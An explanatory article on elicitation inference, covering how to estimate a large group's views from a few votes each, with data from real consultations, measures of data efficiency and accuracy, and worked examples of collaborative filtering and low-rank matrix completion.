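# Inferring the preferences of large populations from few queries

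## Why a population cannot be asked about everything

Elicitation inference means asking each member of a large group a few questions and predicting how they would have answered the rest. It is useful to governments, firms, mediators and AI developers because they act for many people at once, none of whom has time to give a view on every option that matters. The name comes from *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu et al., 2022). Other researchers call much the same task preference inference or vote inference.

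Suppose a city invites 1,000 residents to an online meeting about its budget, and each writes one proposal. To learn exactly where everyone stands, the city would need every resident to vote "agree" or "disagree" on every proposal, for a total of one million votes. At ten seconds a vote, each resident would need about 2.8 hours. If each resident cast only ten votes, they would finish in less than two minutes, but the city would have only 10,000 votes, one percent of the million.

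The vocabulary for such cases comes from economics. The *agent* is the person, institution or AI system that acts on other people's behalf, here the city. A *principal* is a person whose preferences the agent is meant to act on, here a resident. A *perspective*, or statement, is an item that a principal can agree or disagree with, here a proposal. An *elicitation* is one answer from one principal. The *vote matrix* is a table with a row for each principal and a column for each perspective. There are N principals, K perspectives and n elicitations in total. In the meeting, N = 1,000, K = 1,000 and, with ten votes from each resident, n = 10,000.

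Alignment here means getting an agent to act as its principals want. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Alignment is *multi-principal* when "for whom" covers several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a single agent that assists N humans and cannot perfectly match everyone's preferences. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), the principals instead delegate to several machines, which then interact with one another. Some technical work uses "principal" more loosely. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), the principals that influence a language model are objectives, not people.

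### Where the questions come from

The difficulty comes from the number of questions, K, rather than the number of people, N. People vote in parallel, so each person spends ten seconds times K whether the city has a thousand residents or a million, and a referendum with one question works at any size. Konya and colleagues name governance, markets, diplomacy and artificial general intelligence as the settings in which nobody can collect every principal's view on everything relevant, and K becomes unmanageable for a somewhat different reason in each.

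In governance, the matrix of votes grows because the participants write the options. Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, calls this generative voting, and the consultation platforms Polis and Remesh work this way. Each new participant adds a row to the matrix and often a column, so the number of cells grows roughly with the square of the number of participants. If each person submits one proposal and each vote takes ten seconds, ten people can vote on everything in under two minutes, but 300 people need 50 minutes for a single question, before any discussion. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, put the breaking point at a few hundred participants. They see this limit as the reason important deliberations have historically involved a few people who claim to represent many.

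Real consultations confirm this. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid et al., 2026) assembled data from fourteen of them. The table gives the paper's counts for five, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts by division.

| Consultation | Participants | Propositions | Votes | Votes per participant | Share of cells filled |
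|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steuer-debate (taxation, in German) | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | 15 | 62% |
| vtaiwan.uberx (Uber regulation in Taiwan) | 1,921 | 197 | 49,996 | 26 | 13% |
| right-to-assemble (freedom of assembly, in English) | 307 | 1,296 | 7,547 | 25 | 1.9% |
| gc-sante (healthcare, in French) | 25,058 | 1,331 | 226,010 | 9 | 0.7% |
| eurhope (future of Europe, 22 languages) | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 16 | 0.4% |

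Participants in the German tax debate and in eurhope cast nearly the same number of votes, about fifteen each. Those votes filled most of the matrix for the tax debate, which had 25 propositions, but less than half a percent of the matrix for eurhope, which had 4,366. Voting on every proposition in eurhope would take a participant about twelve hours. Even in a consultation about the town of Bowling Green, Kentucky, where participants averaged 111 votes each, the votes covered only an eighth of the cells because there were 896 propositions.

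A random sample of votes, rather than a full matrix, is enough to estimate how popular a proposal is when the list of proposals is fixed, but not when the list grows with the number of participants. If each of the 1,000 residents votes on ten proposals drawn at random, each proposal receives ten votes on average, and the standard error of an approval rate near one half is √(0.25/10), or about 16 percentage points. Inviting another thousand residents does not help, because they bring another thousand proposals and each proposal still receives ten votes on average. To reduce the error to three points, every resident would have to cast more than 200 votes, which would take over half an hour for one question. Approval rates also do not show whether the people who like one proposal are the same people who dislike another, which anyone looking for agreement across opposed groups needs to know.

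Even a single person can have too many preferences to ask about. In an auction of several goods, such as broadcasting licences for different regions, the value of a licence to a bidder depends on which others come with it, so a complete account of the bidder's preferences needs a value for every possible bundle. For m goods there are 2^m bundles, counting the empty one. Ten goods give 1,024 bundles. Thirty give 1,073,741,824, and at ten seconds a bundle the bidder would need about 340 years to value them all.

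Purchases provide some information about preferences without a questionnaire. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* treats a market as a way of sensing what people want, with each purchase as a narrow signal. Purchases give direct evidence only about items such as "this person owns that product" or "this service is available to that person", and not every purchase is deliberate and voluntary. A shopper's receipts don't show what the shopper thinks of a zoning plan, or of most of the combinations of goods the shopper didn't buy.

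Mediators in a violent conflict also have limited time to learn what the wider population would accept, because those positions tend to shift as the conflict or the talks evolve. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) describes work with the United Nations on a live format for learning these positions. A moderator sends an open question to a large group, the participants write answers and vote on one another's, and the moderator reads the results within minutes and decides what to ask next. Each person has time for on the order of ten voting tasks per cycle.

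Their trial, with 110 workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, is also a check on the ten-second figure. The group averaged 136 written answers, 1,537 agree-or-disagree votes and 1,453 choices between two answers in the four minutes given to each question. That is about 27 voting tasks per person, or one every nine seconds. Ten seconds therefore seems fair for short texts and practised, paid participants, but people weighing the terms of a ceasefire might well need longer. Even at this pace, the agree-or-disagree votes covered only about a tenth of the matrix.

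The UN has since used such dialogues during actual negotiations. In January 2021 Stephanie Williams, then its acting special representative in Libya, held one with 1,000 Libyans, the size of the imaginary town meeting, according to the UN mission's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (UNSMIL, 2021). Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, count more than 60 UN dialogues and say that a typical collective dialogue has about ten open questions and takes each participant between 15 and 60 minutes. If 1,000 participants each gave one answer per question, complete voting on ten questions would take each of them 28 hours. In their own project, with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, they used inferred votes to narrow down the statements, then had the participants vote on every item of a short final list, with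 no inference. Asking everyone about everything is workable once K is small, so the difficulty is in shortening the list.

For AI systems, the list has no natural end. Konya and colleagues (2023) contrast a legislature, which passes a few lasting policies at a time and can aim its questions at those, with a powerful AI agent that might take millions of actions a minute (an illustrative figure). Some of those actions affect one person briefly, while others affect everyone for a long time. Nobody can list in advance every situation such a system will meet, and it may serve millions of people who would want different things from it in the same situation. Points of agreement help identify actions that people would welcome, but developers also need to ask about contested points to learn which actions some people would reject. Konya and colleagues therefore suggest gathering views on as diverse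 a set of items as possible, which increases K further.

### The will matrix and its time budget

The same 2023 work also takes the vote matrix to its limit. Its *will matrix* has a row for every living human and a column for every item that describes some feature of a possible future: a policy wish, a moral principle, a video of how a city might look. Each entry records how well the item fits that person's will at a given time, where "will", after Thomas Hobbes, means the final preference on which a person acts once deliberation is over. An agent with this table could score any future for any person. If $w_{ij}$ is the fit between person i and item j, and $m_{jk}$ is the degree to which item j matches a possible future k, then person i's support for that future is

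$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, m_{jk}.$$

Konya and colleagues assume that each person contributes exactly one item, so K = N. They also assume that everyone on Earth has a connected device and knows how to use it, can give a deliberate answer in ten seconds, and does nothing but vote, day and night. Under these assumptions, a year of voting would fill 0.04% of the matrix, and filling all of it would take over 30 lifetimes.

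A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person who voted every ten seconds without stopping would cast 3.16 million votes in a year. With eight billion items to vote on, that would fill 0.04% of the person's row in the table of votes. Completing the row would take 80 billion seconds, which is roughly 2,500 years, or a little over 30 lifetimes of 80 years.

Most of the assumptions make complete voting look more feasible than it is, as the paper acknowledges. A person who voted for one hour a year instead of the whole year would reach only 360 items, about one in every 22 million. The matrix would also change during the voting, since people are born, die and change their minds. One assumption makes the task look harder than it is, because eight billion people would not write eight billion different things, and an agent that merged the duplicates would leave far fewer columns to fill. But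 even if only a million distinct items remained, a person would need 116 days without sleep to fill a full row. The estimate is best read as an indication of scale, and no plausible correction would make complete voting feasible.

The matrix may still be knowable, because its *rank* may have an upper limit, a possibility the paper raises in two footnotes. Rank is the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce a table. If every person's row were a mixture of the same five patterns, anyone who knew the patterns could work out a person's mixture from a few well-chosen answers and compute the rest of the row, however many columns it had. People could still all differ from one another, as the paper expects, because five patterns can be mixed in endless proportions. The paper does not prove that human preferences have this structure. It only remarks that if the rank levels off while the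 matrix grows, a finite number of observations might in theory be enough.

### Missing votes and missing people

The 1,000 residents in the earlier example might come from a city of 500,000. After they cast ten votes each, the city would still lack the 990,000 votes they did not cast and the views of the 499,000 people who never joined the meeting.

Elicitation inference in the strict sense deals with the first gap. Ovadya defines it as approximating how the participants would evaluate every response, given their evaluations of some. Lequeu and colleagues likewise define preference inference over a fixed set of participants. Each participant has cast a few votes, which serve as evidence for the votes they did not cast. A resident who stayed at home has cast no votes, so any prediction about that person has to rest on something else, such as age, neighbourhood or past surveys.

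Closing the first gap does not close the second. Suppose a city has equal numbers of homeowners and tenants, but 70% of the participants are homeowners and 30% are tenants. If 80% of homeowners and 40% of tenants favour a proposal, the completed matrix will show 68% support, while support in the city is 60%. Even if every vote in the matrix is correct, the agent overestimates support in the population it answers to by eight points. Ovadya mentions a familiar polling remedy, adjusting the results for known differences between the participants and the larger group they represent. That works only to the extent that the adjuster knows which differences matter.

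Bilich and colleagues list unrepresentative participants and a poor prediction model as separate risks. They class the first as a failure of the data and propose better sampling and checks on who takes part. For the second, they propose verifying the model. The 2025 project with peacebuilders shows why success on one should not be taken as success on the other. At least 84% of the participants on every side backed each of its final statements in votes they had actually cast. Yet the project's researchers warn against reading these results as the views of Israelis and Palestinians at large, because no round had more than about 120 participants and all of them were civil society peacebuilders.

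Consulting more people does not remove the problem. UNSMIL reports that virtual dialogues and online surveys for Libya's later Structured Dialogue reached 10,451 people. That is a considerable effort in a country of around seven million, but people without an internet connection, time or trust in the process are likely to be scarce among those reached, and asking participants more questions would not bring in the rest. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that inference can complement a consultation whose design already secures broad and representative participation, but cannot replace that participation.

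### The problem as stated in 2022

For the people who do take part, Konya and colleagues reduced the matter to an optimisation problem, which they named elicitation inference optimization: minimise the number n of elicitations needed to approximate the views of N principals across K perspectives. Written out, with V for the full vote matrix and V̂ for the estimate of it, the task is

$$\text{minimise } n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{V} \approx V,$$

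where V̂ has N × K cells and the agent observes only n of them.

Solving this problem requires choosing which principals to ask about which perspectives, and how to predict the remaining cells from the answers. These choices depend on each other, since a prediction method that can carry information from one proposal to another needs fewer votes on each. A third choice is how accurate the approximation "≈" must be. An agent looking for the single most popular proposal can tolerate errors that would make a search for common ground between two hostile groups fail, so the smallest sufficient n depends on how the agent will use the result. In the town meeting, ten votes per resident give a ratio NK/n of 100, so the model has to predict 99 votes for every vote a resident casts.

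## How data efficiency is measured

Konya and colleagues define *data efficiency* as NK/n, the number of cells in the vote matrix divided by the number of elicitations used to fill it. The ratio is 1 if everyone votes on everything and 100 in the town meeting.

### How the ratio grows

If each person casts c votes on average, then n = cN and

$$\frac{NK}{n} = \frac{NK}{cN} = \frac{K}{c}.$$

N cancels. With a fixed list of 200 statements and ten votes per person, the ratio is 20 for a thousand participants and also for a million. It rises with the number of participants only if the list gets longer too, as it does when participants write the statements. If each person contributes one statement, then K = N, and because N = n/c,

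$$\frac{NK}{n} = \frac{N}{c} = \frac{n}{c^2}.$$

If each person casts ten votes, 100 participants cast 1,000 votes and the ratio is 10, while 1,000 participants cast 10,000 votes and the ratio is 100. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of votes, which is what Konya and colleagues mean when they write that data efficiency "scales like O(n)". (Strictly, O(n) means growth no faster than in proportion to n.) In an earlier version of their abstract, they make the stronger claim that data efficiency "grows boundlessly".

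Once c is fixed, this growth follows algebraically. The empirical claim is that the same c keeps the predictions equally accurate as N and K increase. If people had to cast more votes as the list got longer, the ratio would grow more slowly. For example, if c had to rise with the square root of N, the ratio would grow only with the cube root of n, and if c had to rise in proportion to N, it would not grow at all. Konya and colleagues report a constant c for two elicitation protocols (rules for deciding whom to ask about what) built around their prediction model, STUMP.

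In practice c stays nearly constant, for reasons unrelated to prediction. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that those with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per participant. If that pattern held for larger differences, a conversation with twice as many statements would have 14% more votes per participant, and its ratio of statements to votes per participant would be 75% higher.

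Gelauff also compares two groups of conversations. In the first, participants typically voted on nearly every statement available to them. In the second, which were open-ended, they saw only a fraction. The median list had 85 statements in the first group and 208 in the second. The median participant cast 33 votes in the first and 27 in the second, and spent 226 seconds in both. Dividing the median number of statements by the median number of votes gives about 2.6 for the first group and 7.7 for the second. By this ratio, the open-ended conversations look about three times as efficient, even though their participants cast fewer votes and nobody predicted the votes they didn't cast.

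### The ratio in real consultations

The counts that Lequeu and colleagues published give a data efficiency of about 1.6 for the German tax debate, 7.6 for the consultation on Uber in Taiwan, 53 for the one on freedom of assembly and 266 for eurhope. Eurhope's data efficiency is more than 160 times that of the tax debate because its list was much longer, not because its participants answered fewer questions.

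The ratio by itself measures only how sparse the votes are, so asking fewer questions raises it. If the city collected one vote from each resident instead of ten, its data efficiency would rise from 100 to 1,000. If it asked one resident one question, the ratio would reach a million, even if the city filled in the other 999,999 cells by tossing a coin.

The ratio also depends on what one counts. In Gelauff's open-ended conversations, other participants saw only 46% of the submitted statements, mostly because the organisers rejected or never approved the rest. Counting every submission in K, rather than only the statements people could vote on, would roughly double the ratio. In the trial by Bilich and colleagues, the ratio is about 5 if n includes both votes and choices between pairs of answers, and about 10 if it includes only votes. Polis also records an automatic "agree" from each statement's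 author, which looks like a vote in the data but is not an answer to any question.

A useful measure of data efficiency has to account for how much error the agent accepts. Let n(ε) be the smallest number of elicitations with which a method keeps its error at or below ε. Then NK/n(ε) measures efficiency, and two methods are comparable when they work on the same matrix with the same ε. The right kind of error depends on whether the agent wants each statement's approval rate or each person's votes.

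### Approval rates and plain sampling

An agent that wants only approval rates can get them without inference, by asking a random sample of people about each statement. The number of votes needed to estimate a proportion p to within a margin e is

$$n_0 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2},$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Otte, of the animal health service of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, applies the same formula to antibodies in cattle. The worst case is p = 0.5, for which a margin of five percentage points requires 385 votes. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so 385 votes are enough for a city or a continent. Small groups need fewer, because the sample then covers a large part of the group. Social Science Statistics' *Sample Size Calculator* gives the correction as n₀/(1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), which brings the number down to about 278 for the 1,000 residents.

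Plain sampling thus needs at most 385 × K votes, and its data efficiency is NK/(385 × K) = N/385. For a population of 385,000, its data efficiency is already 1,000 without a model.

If every participant writes one statement, plain sampling needs 385 votes from each person, regardless of group size. Its ratio is n/385², which also grows in proportion to n. So for approval rates, O(n) growth does not distinguish inference from ordinary polling. Inference may have the advantage of a smaller c. At ten seconds a vote, 385 votes take over an hour. If a model could reach the same margin with ten votes per person, it would need about 1/38 as many votes.

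The next table gives this baseline for the five consultations, calculated from the counts in Lequeu and colleagues with the correction for small groups. The last column shows how many sampled votes each real vote would have to replace for every approval rate to come within five points.

| Consultation | NK/n | Votes per proposition | Votes needed for ±5 points | Needed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
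| steuer-debate | 1.6 | 648 | 282 | 0.4 |
| vtaiwan.uberx | 7.6 | 254 | 321 | 1.3 |
| right-to-assemble | 53 | 6 | 171 | 29 |
| gc-sante | 148 | 170 | 379 | 2.2 |
| eurhope | 266 | 204 | 382 | 1.9 |

Eurhope has by far the highest ratio, but its propositions averaged 204 votes each, more than half of what plain sampling requires, so inference would have to supply the equivalent of less than one extra vote for every real one. The consultation on freedom of assembly has a fifth of eurhope's ratio but is a much harder case, because six votes give very little information about a proposition. The tax debate needs no inference for its approval rates.

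These figures assume that organisers spread the votes evenly and that the people who vote on a proposition are a random sample of the participants. Polis deliberately departs from this. Gelauff worked out from its source code how the platform chooses the next statement to show. Other things being equal, a statement with ten votes gets 121 times as much weight if everyone agreed with it as if everyone disagreed, and with thirty votes the factor is 961. Unpopular statements can therefore end up with few votes and wide margins of error, even when the average number of votes per statement looks sufficient. A bug disabled this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026.

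Sampling also requires a larger share of participants to vote when the agent needs approval rates for small groups. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes consultations with the US public about how AI assistants should handle sensitive topics. One dialogue, about vaccine information, had 273 participants in three age groups of 82, 107 and 84. Estimating overall approval of a response to within five percentage points would require votes from about 160 of them. Doing the same for each age group would require about 221, so the complete matrix would contain only 1.2 times as many votes as the sample. The project instead inferred the complete matrix from sparse votes and used it to calculate each group's approval. Inference could save the most questions for small groups, but these groups also provide the fewest real votes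 for checking its accuracy.

To check inferred approval rates, one can compare them with true ones. If q_j is the true approval rate of statement j and q̂_j is the inferred rate, the mean absolute error is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} |\hat{q}_j - q_j|.$$

Bilich and colleagues instead report their model's uncertainty about each approval rate, which was ±1.5 points (one standard deviation) at 15 answers per person. About half of those answers were agree-or-disagree votes, roughly six for each text. Six votes alone would leave a standard deviation of about 20 points. Reducing it to 1.5 points by sampling would require about 100 of the 110 participants to vote on every text.

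That would greatly reduce the data needed, but the 1.5 points are the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, not a measurement of how far the inferred rates are from the true ones. If the model's assumptions are wrong, an inferred rate can be wrong even when the estimated uncertainty is small. The paper found that its faster way of calculating the uncertainty appeared overconfident when there were fewer than two answers per person. A more convincing test would have everyone vote on a few statements, hide most of those votes from the model, and compare its estimated approval rates with the real ones.

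### Predictions of individual votes

An agent that wants to know what each person thinks, or which people agree with one another, needs to predict individual votes as well as approval rates. To test these predictions, researchers hide some real votes and see how many the model gets right. Lequeu and colleagues trained their models on 70% of the votes in each consultation, chose the settings with another 15%, and tested the models on the remaining 15%, the held-out votes.

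Suppose the held-out votes contain A agreements, of which the model predicts a correctly, and D disagreements, of which it predicts d correctly. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a+d}{A+D}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{A}+\frac{d}{D}\right).$$

Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ a lot when one answer is more common. Suppose a dataset has 750 agreements and 250 disagreements. A model that always predicts "agree" has an accuracy of 75% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A model that correctly predicts 690 agreements and 110 disagreements has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 68%, because it misses more than half of the disagreements. A model that correctly predicts 600 agreements and 200 disagreements scores 80% on both measures. Real data are lopsided in this way. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of the 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people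 other than the statement's author drew more agreement than disagreement.

The baseline for predicting individual votes is the majority answer, which assumes that everyone votes on each statement as most people did in the training data. This uses no information about individuals, but it is right 80% of the time on a statement with 80% approval. Polis does something similar when it fills in missing votes with the average vote on each statement.

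Predicting the majority answer to each statement can score well even on balanced accuracy. Suppose two statements receive equally many votes, one with 80% approval and the other with 20%. The majority answer gets 80% of the agreements and 80% of the disagreements right, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. The usual 50% baseline is for a model that gives the same answer to every statement, which is much easier to beat. Bilich and colleagues' model predicted 70–80% of held-out votes correctly, and how impressive that is depends on how often the majority answer would have been right on the same votes.

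Held-out votes can also overstate a model's accuracy, because they include only votes that people chose to cast. In Gelauff's data, at least a tenth of participants cast no more than one vote in their first session, and another tenth cast 136 or more. A random 15% of the votes would include about twenty from a person with 136 and usually none from a person with one. The test therefore gives more weight to people on whom the model has the most data, while most of the missing votes it has to predict belong to people on whom it has little. Weighting each participant equally would help, as would reporting separate scores for people with few votes.

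### Accuracy against votes per person

To find out how few questions a method needs, researchers retrain the model on different amounts of data and plot its accuracy against the number of votes per person, because a score at a single value of c doesn't show this. Bilich and colleagues split their data fifty times, using between 5% and 95% of it for training. Accuracy rose steadily at first, then levelled off at around 15 votes per person.

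The number of votes per person beyond which predictions stop improving seems to depend on how accuracy is scored. According to Lequeu and colleagues, Konya's 2022 tests showed no gain in accuracy beyond five votes per person. In their own tests, with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all available votes per person, balanced accuracy kept rising. They take this as evidence that accuracy alone hides some of the improvement. That seems plausible, since better predictions of the rarer answer barely change plain accuracy, but the two teams also used different consultations, which may explain some of the difference. The stopping point affects claims about efficiency because, with 1,000 statements, the ratio of statements to votes per person is 200 at five votes but about 63 at 16.

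These curves also show how many votes each method needs to reach a fixed accuracy. If one method reaches a balanced accuracy of 75% with six votes per person and another with twelve, the first needs half as many votes. This comparison is more informative than a two-point lead in accuracy at ten votes per person, because that lead could correspond to one extra vote per person where the curve is steep or dozens where it is flat.

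When the answers feed into a single decision, the prediction target can be that decision. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (2025) aims to predict the experts' final majority vote accurately with as few queries as possible on average. Some of the reduction in queries again requires no inference. With nine experts and two possible answers, five matching votes settle the majority, so skipping the other four should not count towards a method's data efficiency.

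### A checklist for comparing two methods

A fair comparison of two inference methods, or of one method with no inference, should meet these conditions:

- Both methods use the same matrix and the same rules for counting K and n, without rejected statements or automatic votes. If one method asks for votes and the other for choices between pairs, participants' time is a better measure of cost than the number of answers.
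- Both predict the same held-out votes, and neither used those votes to choose its settings. The test covers several random splits, because a lead smaller than the variation between splits may be luck.
- For approval rates, the comparison includes a random sample with the same number of votes. For individual votes, it includes the majority answer on each statement, taken from the training data.
- The results include accuracy and balanced accuracy, with separate figures for people who cast only a few votes.
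- The comparison covers a range of votes per person and gives the number of elicitations that each method needs for the same error. If a method never gets there, the results say so.
- Inferred approval rates face a check against some statements on which nearly everyone voted, for the whole group and for its smallest subgroups. The largest error appears next to the average.
- A claim about scaling rests on tests at several values of N and K with c held fixed.

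## Predicting missing votes from patterns of agreement

A resident who votes for more bike lanes will probably also vote for bus lanes, and is less likely to want a new car park. If opinions on a thousand proposals are correlated like this, a resident's votes on ten of them help predict the other 990. If the opinions were all independent, those ten votes wouldn't help, and no method could do better than guessing the majority answer on each proposal.

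Mathematicians call filling in a table from some of its cells *matrix completion*. In *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, Candès and Recht (2008) introduce it with a survey in which many people left questions blank. They note that nobody can fill in the blanks without further information about the table, so they assume that it has low rank, or nearly so.

### Why ten votes might be enough

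One way to describe a low-rank table of opinions is a *latent factor model*. It gives person i a short list of r numbers, u, and statement j a list t of the same length. The person's leaning towards the statement is then

$$m_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_{ik}\,t_{jk}.$$

One number might turn out to track attitudes to cars and another attitudes to public spending, but the model infers the numbers from the votes, and nobody has to label them.

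Describing N people and K statements with r factors takes r(N + K) numbers. Of these, r² are redundant, because one can mix and rescale the people's factors and compensate in the statements' factors without changing any leaning. That leaves r(N + K − r) free numbers. The town meeting, with N = K = 1,000 and r = 5, has a million cells but only 5 × 1,995 = 9,975 unknowns, or about ten unknowns per resident. This figure stays close to 2r as the numbers of residents and proposals grow together, so a fixed number of votes per person could, in principle, be enough.

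The city's 10,000 votes only just exceed the 9,975 unknowns, and a yes or no gives less information than a number would. The ratio of votes to unknowns varies a lot among real consultations. With five factors, eurhope has 293,910 unknowns and about three votes for each. The consultation on freedom of assembly has 7,990 unknowns and only 7,547 votes.

Whether five is even roughly the right number of factors is an empirical question. Candès and Recht say only that it is "commonly believed" that a few factors shape a person's tastes. People have quirks and sometimes answer carelessly, so the votes themselves can't have exactly low rank, and the assumption is about the leanings behind them. The best evidence for it is how well low-rank models predict held-out votes. Datasets completed by such models are not evidence for it, because the filled-in votes follow a few patterns by construction. *Representation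 with Incomplete Votes* (2022), for example, used matrix factorisation to fill the gaps in Polis conversations before running experiments on them.

### Neighbours and factors, by hand

Suppose six residents vote on four proposals, with +1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree". Finn leaves after two votes.

| | Bike lanes | Bus lanes | Car park | Wider road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
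| Ben | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Carla | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dev | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ella | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Finn | +1 | ? | −1 | ? |

The majority answer would have Finn reject the bus lanes (three of five did) and accept the wider road (four of five did).

*Collaborative filtering* looks instead at who votes like Finn. First it scores each pair of people by the average product of their votes on the statements both have seen. Finn and Ana agree on both bike lanes and car park, so their similarity is +1. Ben's is also +1, while Carla, Dev and Ella each get −1. Then it averages the other residents' votes, using the similarities s as weights:

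$$\hat{v}_{Fj} = \frac{\sum_i s_{Fi}\,v_{ij}}{\sum_i |s_{Fi}|}.$$

For the bus lanes this gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1, because a "disagree" from someone who always opposes Finn counts as an "agree". For the wider road it gives (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = −0.6. The method therefore predicts that Finn will accept the bus lanes and reject the wider road, which is the opposite of the majority's view on both.

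Lequeu and colleagues also describe a version that compares propositions instead of people. It assumes that a person will vote alike on two propositions that other people treat alike. Gelauff used this idea to check the "agree" vote that Polis automatically records for a statement's author. He predicted each author's vote from their earlier votes and from how strongly other voters' votes on those earlier statements correlated with their votes on the new one. For 18.5% of the statements he could score, he predicted that the author would disagree. Some of these predictions are presumably wrong, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

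The main weakness of neighbour methods is that they need overlapping votes. In the town meeting, if two residents each vote on ten of the 1,000 proposals at random, they have an average of 0.1 proposals in common, so most pairs have no shared proposals to compare. Gelauff required each pair of statements to share at least ten voters, and he could score only about half of the participants' statements.

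A factor model can link people who share no votes, through others who overlap with both. To fit one factor to the example, we first give each resident a score equal to their vote on bike lanes: +1 for Ana, Ben and Finn, −1 for the rest. We then score each proposal by the average product of its votes and the voters' scores. The bike and bus lanes get 1, the car park −1 and the wider road −0.6, because Ben voted for both the bike lanes and the road. Next, we hold the proposals' scores fixed and give each resident the score that best fits their votes. This is Σvt/Σt², where v is the resident's vote on a proposal, t is the proposal's score, and the sums cover the proposals they voted on. Ana's score becomes 1.07, Ben's falls to 0.71 and Finn's stays at 1. Rescoring the proposals with these values moves the wider road from −0.6 to −0.7. Repeating the two steps until the numbers settle gives Finn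 a predicted leaning of about +1 towards the bus lanes and −0.7 towards the road.

In *probabilistic matrix factorisation*, the analyst fixes the number of factors in advance and treats each vote as partly random. For yes/no votes, the probability of agreement can be σ(m), where m is the leaning and

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

A leaning of 0 means a 50% chance of agreement and a leaning of 2 means 88%. The method also starts by assuming that the factors are probably close to zero, which stops it from inferring extreme views from one or two answers. Some versions add numbers, separate from the factors, for how readily each person agrees in general and how popular each statement is overall. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a version with an overall level, one of these numbers for each person and each statement, and factors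 for the variation that these don't explain.

### Completion without fixing the number of factors

Nobody knows in advance how many factors a consultation needs, so one approach is to look for the table of lowest rank that fits the observed cells. Candès and Recht explain that all known exact algorithms for this are far too slow for tables of any useful size, and they propose minimising the *nuclear norm* instead, which a computer can do efficiently. Any table is a sum of separate patterns, and each of its *singular values* measures the strength of one pattern. Rank is the number of patterns with non-zero strength, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths.

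The smallest case has two people and two statements. Three cells hold a 1 and the fourth is unknown:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The nuclear norm is 2.83 if x = −1, 2.24 if x = 0, and 2, the lowest possible value, if x = 1. So minimising it fills the gap with 1, and the completed table has a single pattern. With real votes, a perfect fit to the observed cells would also reproduce people's careless answers. Candès and Plan (2009), in *Matrix Completion with Noise*, therefore allow an imperfect fit, minimising the misfit to the observed cells plus a penalty on the nuclear norm.

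### What the guarantees require

Candès and Recht proved that minimising the nuclear norm recovers most low-rank tables exactly. For an N × N table of rank r, it succeeds with very high probability if the number of observed cells n satisfies

$$n \ge C\,N^{1.2}\,r\log N,$$

where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. This holds for ranks up to about $N^{0.2}$, which is only 4 when N is 1,000. For higher ranks the exponent rises to 1.25.

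The theorem also requires that the observed cells be a uniform random sample and that the patterns spread across many rows and columns. Candès and Recht show why spread matters with a table of zeros that has a single 1 in one corner. The table has rank one, but a random sample of 90% of its cells would still have a one-in-ten chance of containing only zeros. They measure the spread by *coherence*, which ranges from 1, when all rows contribute equally to the patterns, to N/r, when one row makes up a pattern by itself. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (2009) notes that when coherence is low, each cell can be expected to provide about the same amount of information.

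Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, brought the requirement close to the minimum. Any method needs on the order of N r log N cells, and nuclear-norm minimisation needs that number multiplied by a further power of log N. The logarithm arises partly because a row or column with no observations is impossible to fill. When cells arrive at random, it takes about N log N of them to reach every row, because many land in rows already reached.

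These results describe how the number of votes needed grows, but they don't give the number for a particular meeting. One of the bounds in Candès and Plan's survey contains (log N)⁶, which exceeds 100,000 when N is 1,000, so the bound requires more cells than the table has. Their simulations are more informative. They generated tables of rank two, added noise with a standard deviation of 1, and showed the algorithm 20% of the cells. The typical error was 0.24 for a 1,000 × 1,000 table, much smaller than the typical noise in a single observation, and 0.99 for a 100 × 100 table. Although the share of observed cells was the same, the large table had 200 observations per row and the small one had only 20.

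Votes are a harder case, because a "yes" doesn't show how strongly a person agrees. Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, assume that each vote is random with a probability that depends on the leaning, as in the formula for σ(m) above. They also assume that no leaning exceeds some limit α, that the table of leanings has approximately low rank, and that the observed cells are random. Then, with high probability, the average squared error of the estimated leanings is at most

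$$C_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{r(N+K)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1+\frac{(N+K)\log(NK)}{n}}.$$

Setting K = N and n = cN, where c is the number of votes per person, turns this into

$$C_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2r}{c}}\,\sqrt{1+\frac{4\log N}{c}}.$$

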